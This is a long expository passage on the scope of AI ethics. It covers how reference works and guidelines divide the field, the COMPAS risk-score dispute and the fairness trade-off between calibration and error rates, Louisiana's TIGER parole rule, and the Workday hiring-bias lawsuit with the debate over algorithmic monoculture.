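# How the ethics of AI divides into data ethics, power, warfare and superintelligence

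## What data ethics covers and what is set apart from it

The ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of applied ethics concerned with how people should build and use machines that do work otherwise requiring human intelligence, and which such machines they should not build at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in its 2026 revision, dates the first publications on machine ethics to the early 2000s and the first conference on AI ethics to 2012. Much of the work since then concerns decisions about individuals, such as a bank turning down a loan, an employer filtering job applications, or a website collecting more about its visitors than they realise. Three other concerns are far larger in scale. AI may change who holds economic and political power. Armed forces use it to find and attack targets. Some researchers also expect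 machines that outperform people at nearly everything, and fear that nobody will be able to control them. Authors disagree about whether these three concerns belong in the same subject as decisions about individuals, partly because some use the term "data ethics" more broadly than others.

### Data ethics, wide and narrow

Reference works still cite the definition in *What is Data Ethics?* (Floridi and Taddeo, 2016), which describes data ethics as the branch of ethics that studies moral problems in data, algorithms, and the practices of the people who work with them. The ethics of data deals with the collection and analysis of large datasets. One problem is re-identification, where someone links several anonymous datasets and recovers the names. Another concerns what Floridi and Taddeo call group privacy. Even when a dataset conceals every individual in it, its owner may still be able to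 pick out a type of person, by age or ethnicity for instance, and treat that type badly. The ethics of algorithms covers who is responsible when a program does something its designers did not foresee, and how to audit programs for discrimination. The ethics of practices covers professional duties, above all those concerning consent, user privacy, and the use of data for a purpose other than the original one.

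A refused credit card, an example from the Stanford entry, shows how the three overlap. The lender may have bought spending records that the applicant gave a shop for another purpose. Its software may have learned from past loans that people in her district repay late, and marked her down for her address. She cannot find out which pattern counted against her. With machine learning, where software extracts patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, the programmer often cannot either. Philosophers call this opacity. Somebody at the bank chose the data, somebody approved the software, and it may be unclear which of them owes her an answer. Because most problems involve all three, Floridi and Taddeo prefer to call them axes and treat each problem as a point with a position on every axis.

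*The Ethics of Algorithms* (2016), by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, divides the algorithmic part further, into six concerns. Three are about the evidence behind a decision, which may be inconclusive, impossible to inspect, or bad to begin with. Two are about effects, namely unfair outcomes and gradual changes in how people see and organise the world. The last is traceability, the difficulty of finding out what caused a harm and who is responsible for it. The refused applicant could raise nearly all of these concerns.

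Floridi and Taddeo use a short history to argue that data, rather than the computer or the robot, should be at the centre of the subject. In the late 1960s, writers on computers and ethics discussed the professional responsibility of designers and users. In the mid-1980s they turned to the computer itself, as a tool that people can adapt to almost any purpose, and after 2000 to information. Each change followed a change in technology. Floridi and Taddeo think labels such as "robo-ethics" are a step backwards, since the new difficulties come from what the hardware does with software and data. They concede that the latest move, from information to data, is "probably more semantic than conceptual".

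Their definition is very wide. It includes AI, artificial agents and robots, and they want data ethics to be a "macroethics", one framework for all the moral problems of data science. Taken literally, it would cover a weapon that picks its own targets, since that is a robot that runs algorithms on data. But the problems they list are privacy, consent, transparency, trust, discrimination and professional responsibility, not war, monopoly or machines that escape control. Other authors define the field more narrowly or differently. In *Aspects of Data Ethics in a Changing World*, the statistician David Hand (2018) discusses ownership of data, consent, trustworthiness, privacy and confidentiality. In *Making sense of data ethics*, Hasselbalch (2019) proposed a "data ethics of power", which would study how interest groups in European policymaking compete to define data ethics.

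From here on, this report uses "data ethics" in the narrower sense, to mean the moral study of how people collect and use data and how algorithms make decisions about people. Its central topics are privacy, consent, bias, explanation and accountability. This choice of definition leaves open whether the same principles apply more widely.

### Power, warfare and superintelligence

The three large-scale concerns are the strands that many authors set apart from data ethics in this sense.

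Power is the ability to shape what others can do or what happens to them, whether or not its holder uses it unfairly. A company that runs the search engine nearly everyone uses can influence what a whole population reads, even if its rankings favour nobody. A government that can watch every citizen has power over them even if it has wronged none of them. Better data or a fairer algorithm would not remove this power. The moral question is one of legitimacy, which concerns whether a person or body has the right to hold and use power, not how good its decisions are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three reasons to expect an unjust distribution of wealth if markets are left to themselves. AI firms work largely without regulation, their markets tend towards monopoly, and their assets are mostly intangible, which makes them hard for any single state to control. The encyclopedia uses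 John Rawls's standard of justice, under which a distribution is just if people would choose it without knowing which place in society they would occupy.

Warfare covers the use of AI by armed forces. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Decision support is software that recommends, for instance, a target or a sentence, while a person formally decides. It is used in civilian life as well as in war, and the Stanford entry lists "bail is denied" and "target identified and engaged" side by side as outputs of one kind of system. Quite different standards apply to the two uses, however. In war, international humanitarian law requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to keep force proportionate, and to use it only where military necessity demands. Critics of autonomous weapons add that they would make killing easier and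 take responsibility away from people. Some argue that they open a responsibility gap, in which neither a human nor the machine can fairly be held responsible for a harm. Defenders reply that machines might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do. The American defence research agency DARPA was proposing "completely autonomous" attack vehicles in 1983. Critics dismissed that as fantasy in 1986, but such weapons now exist, at least for easily identified targets such as ships, vehicles and buildings.

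Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all fields. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that such a machine could design still better machines, and so would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People worry that this condition may not be met. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Not everyone who expects superintelligence expects disaster. Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, both foresee very capable machines and hope for good results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, think the danger follows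 from the capability.

### How reference works draw the lines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the ethics of AI exists in two versions, six years apart, that share much of their material. When the philosopher Vincent Müller wrote the first version, published in 2020, he had no authoritative survey to follow and said that he had to "propose an ordering where little order exists". He used ten themes: privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, human-robot interaction, employment, autonomy, machine ethics, artificial moral agency, and the singularity. Superintelligence had its own section, the one on the singularity. Weapons were an example under autonomy, next to self-driving cars, and there was no section on politics.

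Müller's 2020 version did discuss politics, however. It covered political propaganda on social media and the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a consultancy used Facebook data to influence voters, under the manipulation of behaviour, as a possible harm to individual autonomy. The 2026 revision lists the same affair among threats to democracy, under the new heading "Society, Politics, Economics", and so treats it as a harm to the electorate and not only to individual voters. The revised entry also describes the earlier habit as "an unhealthy obsession with individual choice" at the expense of social and political conditions. Employment, which used to have its own section, moved under the new heading as well. Weapons remained an example of an autonomous system, and superintelligence kept its section.

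The order of topics is easy to overinterpret, since an encyclopedia has to put them in some order. The revised entry says the 2020 order has "held up reasonably well", but it also warns against treating any such order as neutral. Which problems look important often depends on where people live and what they have to fear. Racial discrimination and economic injustice matter more in some societies than in others, and superintelligence perhaps seems most central to people in affluent and peaceful ones.

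The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* also has sections by topic, but its opening paragraph classifies the main issues by date. Short-term issues, in the early twenty-first century, include weapons, self-driving cars, biased software in courts, privacy and opacity. Medium-term issues, from the 2040s to the end of the century, include the governance of AI, the legal status of machines and mass automation. Long-term issues, from the 2100s, include the singularity, mass unemployment and the colonisation of space. This scheme groups warfare with data ethics because both are already current issues, and places only superintelligence in the distant future.

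The dates have proved inaccurate. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, some twenty years before the date given for governance, and by 2026 the Stanford entry described the effect of AI on the labour market as clearly visible. A more basic problem is that sorting issues by date doesn't separate them by kind. The Internet Encyclopedia places self-driving cars and autonomous weapons in the same period, under the heading of autonomous systems, but the objections to them are of different kinds. By its own account, most people regard deaths from self-driving cars as a regrettable side effect of a useful technology, whereas some philosophers hold that killing by an autonomous weapon is always wrong.

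Bernd Stahl, who works on the ethics of computing, sorts issues by a third principle, where they come from. He distinguishes issues that arise from machine learning (such as opacity and the handling of data), general problems of life in a digital world, and metaphysical questions (such as whether machines could be conscious). The first group is close to data ethics in the narrow sense, and superintelligence belongs in the third. Power and warfare fit most naturally into the second, but that group is broad enough to hold almost anything, so placing them there shows little about how the two are related.

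### What the guidelines of 2016 to 2020 covered

Besides the lists that philosophers drew up, companies, governments and professional bodies issued many sets of ethical principles for AI between about 2015 and 2020, and several researchers counted what was in them. The counts are now dated, but they are the best record of what the people who wrote these documents thought the ethics of AI covered.

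Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) conducted the larger survey, published in *Artificial Intelligence*. They found 84 documents, 88 per cent of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had a document of its own. The survey identified eleven recurring principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The least common were sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6). No principle appeared in all 84, and the same word often had different meanings in different documents.

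Four of the five leading principles come from data ethics. This is weaker evidence of the neglect of other topics than it looks, because the survey counted principles rather than problems. It counted "peace" under beneficence, the principle of doing good, and "safety" under the avoidance of harm. A document could therefore discuss war at length without war appearing separately in the totals.

Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist then at Tübingen, counted the topics covered by 22 prominent guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), and his results bear more directly on the strands. He credited a guideline with a topic only if it had at least a paragraph on it, unless the whole document was very short.

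| Topic | Guidelines, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 18 |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 |
| Transparency | 16 |
| Safety and cybersecurity | 16 |
| Common good and well-being | 16 |
| Future of employment | 9 |
| Military use, dual use and the AI arms race | 8 |
| Hidden costs, such as energy and low-paid labelling work | 2 |

About a third of the documents dealt with warfare. Political power received less attention, and only two guidelines, the Montréal Declaration and the 2019 report of the AI Now Institute, explicitly addressed democratic control of AI. In the fuller list of gaps in the 2019 preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff found it astonishing that hardly any guideline discussed automated propaganda, deepfakes or election fraud, and he noted that none mentioned industry funding of university research.

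On superintelligence, he concludes that no guideline discussed the dangers of artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. This is hard to accept because his sample includes the OpenAI Charter, which is about artificial general intelligence from its first lines, and the Asilomar AI Principles, one of which calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks. It would be fairer to say that only a few documents discussed the topic, and that they came from organisations with a special interest in it.

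His view of the omission also changed. In the preprint, he considered it the most striking gap. In the published version, he held that some gaps, such as political abuse and hidden costs, had no good reason, but that leaving out general AI was justifiable because the technology was "purely speculative". He added that guidelines might still discuss prohibiting research on it, since many in the field thought it likely. Six years later, that justification is much weaker, because avoiding existential risk is now a common theme in the major AI companies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

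Hagendorff suggests that privacy, fairness and accountability appear most often because engineers can offer technical fixes for them. For example, one can measure whether a program refuses one group more often than another, and companies had already released tools for doing so. There is no comparable tool for the concentration of power. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the common good has no technical fix either, yet it appears in 16 of the 22 guidelines, as often as transparency. Hagendorff acknowledges that his choice of documents also affected the results, because he read only guidelines in English and left out those on robots. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues have since extended this kind of work to 200 documents in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023).

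We can learn from the lists what their writers thought worth including, but much less about what anyone did. Hagendorff cites an experiment by Andrew McNamara and colleagues, who asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to make ethical decisions drawn from software work. Some saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, and some did not. The two groups' answers showed no statistically significant difference.

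### Four questions for every case

Grouping problems by topic, date or origin divides the field in different ways, and none of these groupings explains why two problems belong together. It is more useful to ask the same four questions about each case: who is harmed, which moral standard applies, what evidence exists, and who can remedy the harm. These overlap with the questions of classical risk analysis, in which Sven Ove Hansson asks who is exposed to a risk, who may benefit and who makes the decisions. Evidence and remedy deserve separate questions because the strands of AI ethics seem likely to differ on both.

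These questions are fairly easy to answer for the refused credit card. The harm falls on an identifiable applicant, and perhaps on others like her. The relevant standards are fairness between applicants and her claim to an explanation. The evidence is in the lender's records, which an auditor can examine for differences between groups. The lender can reverse the decision, and a regulator or a court can compel it to. However, the Stanford entry notes that she has to identify the responsible company, prove what it did and perhaps what it intended, find a court that accepts jurisdiction, and then get the judgment enforced.

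Some of the answers differ in other cases. If one company screens the applicants for every bank in the country, individuals are still refused, but there is also the question of whether anyone should hold that position, which auditing for bias cannot settle. If the software recommends targets, an audit could usefully show that it misidentifies one group of people more often than another, but still leave open whether a particular attack was lawful. With superintelligence, the possible victims include everyone, the evidence consists largely of arguments and of experiments on weaker systems, and the people who would have to put things right might no longer be able to.

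These comparisons help decide whether two problems belong to one field. A field is a stock of concepts, methods and remedies that people carry from one problem to the next. This saves work when two cases get the same answers, but a borrowed method can mislead when the answers differ. For example, someone might treat a clean bias audit of a weapon as permission to use it. A shared technology is weak evidence that two problems belong to one field, since the same model can sort job applications and intelligence reports. Two cases may also match only in part, calling for the same kind of evidence but different moral standards, or the reverse.

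## A risk score in a criminal court

The standard example in data ethics has higher stakes than a refused credit card, because it concerns a score that American judges may see before deciding whether to send someone to prison. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that estimates how likely people are to commit another crime. Northpointe, a company now called equivant, designed it to help corrections departments place offenders and plan their treatment. The program uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score, from one to ten, the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general, and of violent reoffending.

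Eric Loomis scored high on all three. Wisconsin prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision, and the risk scores, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five more under supervision. But the report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison.

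Loomis argued on appeal that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He could not check its accuracy because the company kept the formula secret. He also objected that it described people like him rather than him individually, and that it took his sex into account. His expert witness said that the court did not even know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal without a dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score if they observe certain cautions, and that other factors independently supported Loomis's sentence. The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That claim is impossible to verify, and it is an odd defence of using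 the score, since it implies that the judge hardly needed it. If the score did affect the sentence, Loomis had good reason to ask how it worked.

### ProPublica's audit and the company's reply

Outsiders can investigate whether such scores are accurate, and for whom, without the formula. The best-known attempt is *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. Its reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 pretrial assessments, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They then matched these assessments to criminal records by name and date of birth. They defined a reoffender as someone with a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets or missed court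 hearings.

To compare errors, the reporters took 7,214 people with two years of records and counted every score of five or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who scored medium or high. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who scored low. The positive predictive value is the share of people with medium or high scores who reoffended.

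| Broward County, two-year follow-up | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffending rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. White reoffenders were much more likely than black ones to have a low score. The disparity remained when the reporters counted only scores of eight or more, with false positive rates of 16 per cent for black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants.

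The company, equivant, reanalysed the same data and "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. Its case rests on the last row of the table. Roughly six in ten people with a medium or high score reoffended, whether black or white, so a judge who read the score the same way for everyone would not be misled about either group. Other critics of ProPublica made a similar point about calibration, which requires each score, from one to ten, to correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

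### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were measuring different things, and that no adjustment of the score could have satisfied both. Four quantities are involved. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the positive predictive value, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate, all written as fractions between 0 and 1. Then

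FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and a share 1 − FNR of them have a high score, which gives pN × (1 − FNR) correct warnings. The ratio of correct to mistaken warnings is PPV to 1 − PPV, so multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of mistaken ones. These all concern the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend, so dividing by (1 − p)N gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

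Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,200 people each. Half of the first group reoffends. Of these 600 people, 65 per cent have a high score, which makes 390 correct warnings. Since correct warnings are 60 per cent of the total, there are 650 warnings, of which 260 are mistaken. The false positive rate is 260 out of 600, or about 43 per cent. In the second group, 30 per cent reoffend. The score correctly warns of 234 of these 360 people, so there are 390 warnings, of which 156 are mistaken. The false positive rate is 156 out of 840, or about 19 per cent. A high score means the same in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in both, yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high score in the first group.

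In Broward County, PPV and FNR also differed between the groups, but the difference in reoffending rates explains most of the gap in false positive rates. If we keep PPV and FNR for black defendants the same and lower only their reoffending rate, from 51 to 39 per cent, the formula gives a false positive rate of 27 per cent instead of 45.

The conflict disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if the predictions are perfect. Otherwise, someone has to choose which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculates that equalising the false positive rates in Broward while holding PPV at 59 per cent for both groups would mean wrongly giving a low score to about 70 per cent of black reoffenders. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. But then two defendants with the same score could get different labels because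 of their race, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the Broward dataset contained too many reoffenders, and that the overall reoffending rate was 36.2 per cent instead of 45.1. Correcting this hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it lowers the positive predictive values, which the company relied on.

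The other problem is harder to correct, because the records show arrests rather than offences. According to federal figures cited by Chouldechova, the police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Many people counted as non-reoffenders may therefore have reoffended without being arrested. If the police catch members of one group more often, some of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing rather than behaviour, and the error affects both sides' measures.

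### Audit, explanation, appeal and a choice of measure

Data ethics has remedies for a case like this, and they serve different purposes. ProPublica's audit could reveal a pattern across thousands of people without access to the formula because Florida makes the relevant records public. An audit like this can help a regulator or county decide whether to keep using a product, but Loomis could not have learned from it why his own score was high.

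For that he needed an explanation. *Machine Bias*, the article that accompanied ProPublica's analysis, reports that the company gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, including the use of education and employment, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. Secrecy causes trouble for the company too. When a paper in the journal *Science Advances* described COMPAS in 2018 as using 137 inputs, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called this "highly misleading", because most of the 137 items assess an offender's needs and are not used to predict risk. The complaint may be justified, but outsiders would make fewer such mistakes if they could see the model. A defendant needs to know which facts about him raised the score, how much they counted, and which population the program compared him with, but he does not necessarily need the source code.

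An explanation is useful in practice only if someone who finds a mistake can appeal to a person with the authority to correct it. Loomis could appeal. He had two hearings after his sentence, called an expert, and took the case to the state's highest court, but without the formula he could argue only in general terms that the score might be wrong.

The last remedy is to choose a fairness measure openly and defend the choice. That defence depends heavily on how the score is used, because the same error rates can be acceptable for one use and not for another. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which everyone with a high score gets the maximum sentence and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the gap between the maximum and minimum sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If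 the law allowed between two and seven years, the Broward rates would mean that, among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants would get about a year more on average than white defendants. When a high score leads to counselling or job training, a false positive may be a benefit, and missing people who need help could be the worse error.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers and lawyers have proposed that people have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, not necessarily a human one. If "calibrated" has its statistical meaning, COMPAS came close to meeting this standard in Broward County while producing the disparity ProPublica objected to. Accepting the proposal therefore means taking a side in the dispute, and its supporters need to say why calibration matters more than equal error rates.

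### Can a formal measure settle what is fair?

Many critics think that comparing rates misses the point. A technical remedy for bias needs a mathematical definition of fairness, and people do not agree on one. A score could also satisfy any of the definitions and still be unjust to someone. Suppose a program counts a poor employment record against defendants. It may predict reoffending accurately, and its errors may fall equally on every race, but a defendant who grew up where there were few jobs could still reasonably complain that the court is punishing him for that. None of the rates in the table would reflect this complaint.

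Sex raises a similar difficulty. Loomis objected that COMPAS considered it. But in Broward County, which used no separate version for women, ProPublica found that 47.5 per cent of women with a high score reoffended, against 61.2 per cent of men. Ignoring sex would therefore overstate the risk that many women pose, while considering it means that a man may get a worse score than a woman with the same record. Which is worse depends on what equal treatment requires, a question that more data will not answer.

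Chouldechova accepts much of this, and says that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", but replies that judges without a score make mistakes too. She cites a large body of research in which statistical instruments tend to predict more accurately than professionals do, and studies of racial bias in human decisions. Abandoning the scores would leave those errors in place and make them harder to see. This is a good argument for measuring the errors of judges as well as those of programs, but a weaker defence of any particular score. By ProPublica's calculation, COMPAS ranked a random pair of defendants in the right order only about 64 per cent of the time. Better prediction would still answer only part of the question a judge faces, since a sentence also serves purposes other than preventing reoffending.

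The objection succeeds against anyone who claims that passing some measure makes a score fair, but the measures are still useful. Before 2016, county officials could adopt COMPAS without noticing that they were choosing between two kinds of equality. Since Chouldechova's proof, people can at least ask officials who adopt such a score which kind they chose and why.

### Risk scores in 2025 and 2026

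The Broward figures describe one county more than a decade ago, so they are not evidence about the tools in use today. The legal position has changed less. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place. It is uncertain how much weight Wisconsin judges give the score. In *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, a thesis based on the state's corrections data and interviews, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) found that sentence length may not correspond to COMPAS risk level, which suggests that judges do depart from the score.

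The use of risk scores has spread well beyond sentencing. According to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, the US Department of Justice listed 315 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory and classed 114 as high-impact. Federal prisons use statistical predictions of misconduct to assign new inmates to security levels, and the department's PATTERN tool predicts reoffending. Michigan plans to start testing software from the non-profit Recidiviz in several men's prisons on 1 December 2026, to help decide how closely staff supervise prisoners and which courses they may take. bzh.life's *У в'язницях США штучний інтелект прогнозуватиме, наскільки небезпечними можуть бути ув'язнені* reports that the corrections department expects the software to predict violence about 30 per cent more accurately, but has not explained how it arrived at this figure.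 It is also unclear whether the software will make the decision or only advise staff. The European Union's AI Act lists tools that assess the risk of reoffending among its high-risk systems.

Since August 2024, Louisiana law has allowed only prisoners whom a program called TIGER rates as low risk to apply for parole. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have a higher rating, although not all of them would otherwise qualify. Seven experts told ProPublica and the local newsroom Verite News, which investigated the law in 2025, that no other state uses risk scores to exclude people automatically. Monthly paroles fell from an average of 32 in 2023 to six after the law took effect. The score cannot explain the whole decline, because the same law also required a unanimous vote of the parole board and a longer clean disciplinary record. One of TIGER's creators said it was meant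 to direct counselling and training to the prisoners who needed them most. Under the law, a prisoner whose risk it overrates can lose the chance to apply for parole.

### What the case takes for granted

The argument over COMPAS has been long and technical, but it started from a good deal of agreement. Loomis was an identifiable person who could say what the score had done to him, and nobody in the case disputed that a Wisconsin court had the right to sentence him. They disagreed about how the court should use that right, and better evidence or a better procedure could in principle resolve much of that disagreement.

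Reporters also had a record of outcomes. They could count how many of the people Broward County had scored appeared in the arrest records within two years. The record omits unsolved crimes, and nobody can observe what people in jail would have done if they had been free. But it covered thousands of similar decisions, which made it possible to calculate an error rate.

The route of appeal is the easiest of these conditions to remove. In 2021 Alonzo Allen, a Louisiana prisoner with a moderate TIGER score, went before the parole board. One member asked whether the tool might be wrong, a prison warden spoke for him, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. Calvin Alexander, who is 70, nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, had the same score and a similar criminal history. He had taken the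 classes the board asked for, but prison officials cancelled his hearing, which was due in September 2024, a month after the new law took effect. His score is based mostly on facts from before his imprisonment, and he says officials told him that nothing he did could change it.

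## Hiring software shared by many employers, and economic power

Rejected job applicants can try another employer, whereas defendants and prisoners usually deal with one court or one parole board. This second chance partly serves the same purpose as an appeal in court. It helps less if the next employer uses the same software, which is roughly what Derek Mobley says happened to him.

Mobley, a Black American over 40 who has said he deals with anxiety and depression, lost his job in IT around 2017. He has a finance degree and applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday, a large supplier of personnel software. All of them turned him down. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, one rejection arrived in the middle of the night on a weekend, which convinced him that no person had read his application. The timing suggests automation but is not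 evidence of discrimination. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in a federal court in California.

His main claim is disparate impact, which means that a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday replied that it only supplies software. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case and accepted that the company might count as the employers' agent. However, one man's rejections can't show much about a system that handles applications for thousands of employers.

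The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a group. Four more plaintiffs over 40 had joined Mobley, each alleging hundreds of applications and almost no interviews, and others could now receive notice of the case and opt in. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin reasoned that the group's claims share one question, whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40. Common evidence could answer it even if employers weigh the recommendations differently. The ruling was preliminary, so Workday could still try to show that the applicants' situations differ, and the court did not decide whether the software discriminates.

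More than 15,000 people had joined the case by October 2026. In June, Lin let most of the claims under California law proceed. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, one of them is that the software screens people out for things like gaps in their employment history, which could count against anyone who has been ill. In September the plaintiffs asked for a much larger class action, covering race, sex, age and disability. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that they argued the case is too expensive and complex for people to bring alone.

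Workday opposed the class action on 10 November 2026 and also asked the judge to dissolve the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The suit concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job advertisement, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might reconsider. Workday says that two different companies built them from different data, that each customer decides whether to use them and how to configure them, and that most customers never used Candidate Skills Match. It also says that its tools assess only qualifications and that it tests them for bias. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Lin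 had not yet ruled on dissolving the age group, and that a hearing on the class action is due in March 2027.

### What a bias audit compares

As a bias case, *Mobley* resembles the dispute over COMPAS. Identifiable people say that a score harmed them, the standard is equal treatment of groups, and a court can order a remedy. The usual American test is the four-fifths rule. Suppose an employer's software recommends half of all white applicants, the highest rate for any group. Regulators may investigate if it recommends fewer than 40 per cent of another group and the difference is statistically significant.

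The result depends heavily on which applications the auditor counts together. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Across all employers, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. When the researchers tested each position separately, about one position in ten failed for Black applicants, even after correcting for the number of tests. Those positions had received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. An audit of the pooled data would not have revealed these failures. The official worked example for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to pool data in this way.

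This finding complicates both sides' cases in *Mobley*. Workday could pass an audit of its whole business while some of its customers' vacancies still put older applicants at a disadvantage. But if the disadvantage varies between vacancies, it is harder for the plaintiffs to argue that a single trial can settle the matter for everyone.

### Ten employers, one system

Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 per cent. If all ten use an identical system with the same threshold, anyone rejected by one is rejected by all, so 50 per cent of applicants are rejected everywhere. Each employer rejects half of its applicants in both cases, and if it rejects half of every race and half of each sex, a bias audit finds nothing wrong in either.

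Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that the second situation can wrong people even though no group does worse than another. They concede that an employer who hires for a silly reason, such as a liking for puns, ordinarily serves its own interests badly but does not wrong the people it turns down. In their view, applicants have no general right to a sensible hiring decision, though racial discrimination or a broken promise would wrong them.

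Machine learning often picks up accidental patterns in the data. One system seemed able to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which the scanners in ambulances stamped on their images. Hiring software could make the same kind of mistake if the few graduates of some college in its training data happened to be bad employees. If one employer made this mistake, it would be a nuisance to the college's other graduates. If most employers made it, those graduates would lose access to a large part of the labour market. Creel and Hellman hold that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. An accurate rule has some justification because it helps employers find good workers, but they think even that may not be enough when the exclusion is nearly complete.

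They do not defend the premise that broad exclusion is wrong, which they say would take an article or a book. Instead, they point to several theories under which such exclusion would be wrong, including Rawls's concern for the worst off and accounts of freedom that require an adequate range of options. The objection to shared software therefore depends largely on whether it excludes more people.

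### The number of jobs stays the same

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, deny that it does. Suppose we add jobs to the example, so that 1,000 people apply to ten employers with 50 vacancies each. About 999 of them pass at least one screening with ten independent systems, against 500 with a shared system. But there are 500 jobs either way, so 500 people end up without one. The figures of 0.1 and 50 per cent measure how many applicants fail every screening. They would measure how many go without work only if employers with separate systems also created more jobs. Employers who share a ranking don't all hire the same people either, because once one employer hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up.

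In a manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that only people who get past the software have had a chance at the job, because only their applications reach a person. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began. They accept that an interview is useful practice, but see little value in passing a screening the applicant never hears about and that leads to no job. This seems right, but it covers only a single round of hiring with a fixed number of jobs.

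Over repeated rounds of hiring, separate systems can leave the same people unemployed every year, as shared software with a fixed ranking would, Hedden and Raghavan show. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. The first firm ranks them Ana, Ben, Carla, and the second ranks them Carla, Ben, Ana, so Ana and Carla get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Ben is still second on both lists and again goes without work. If the firms shared a ranking, any change in who came last would change who missed out.

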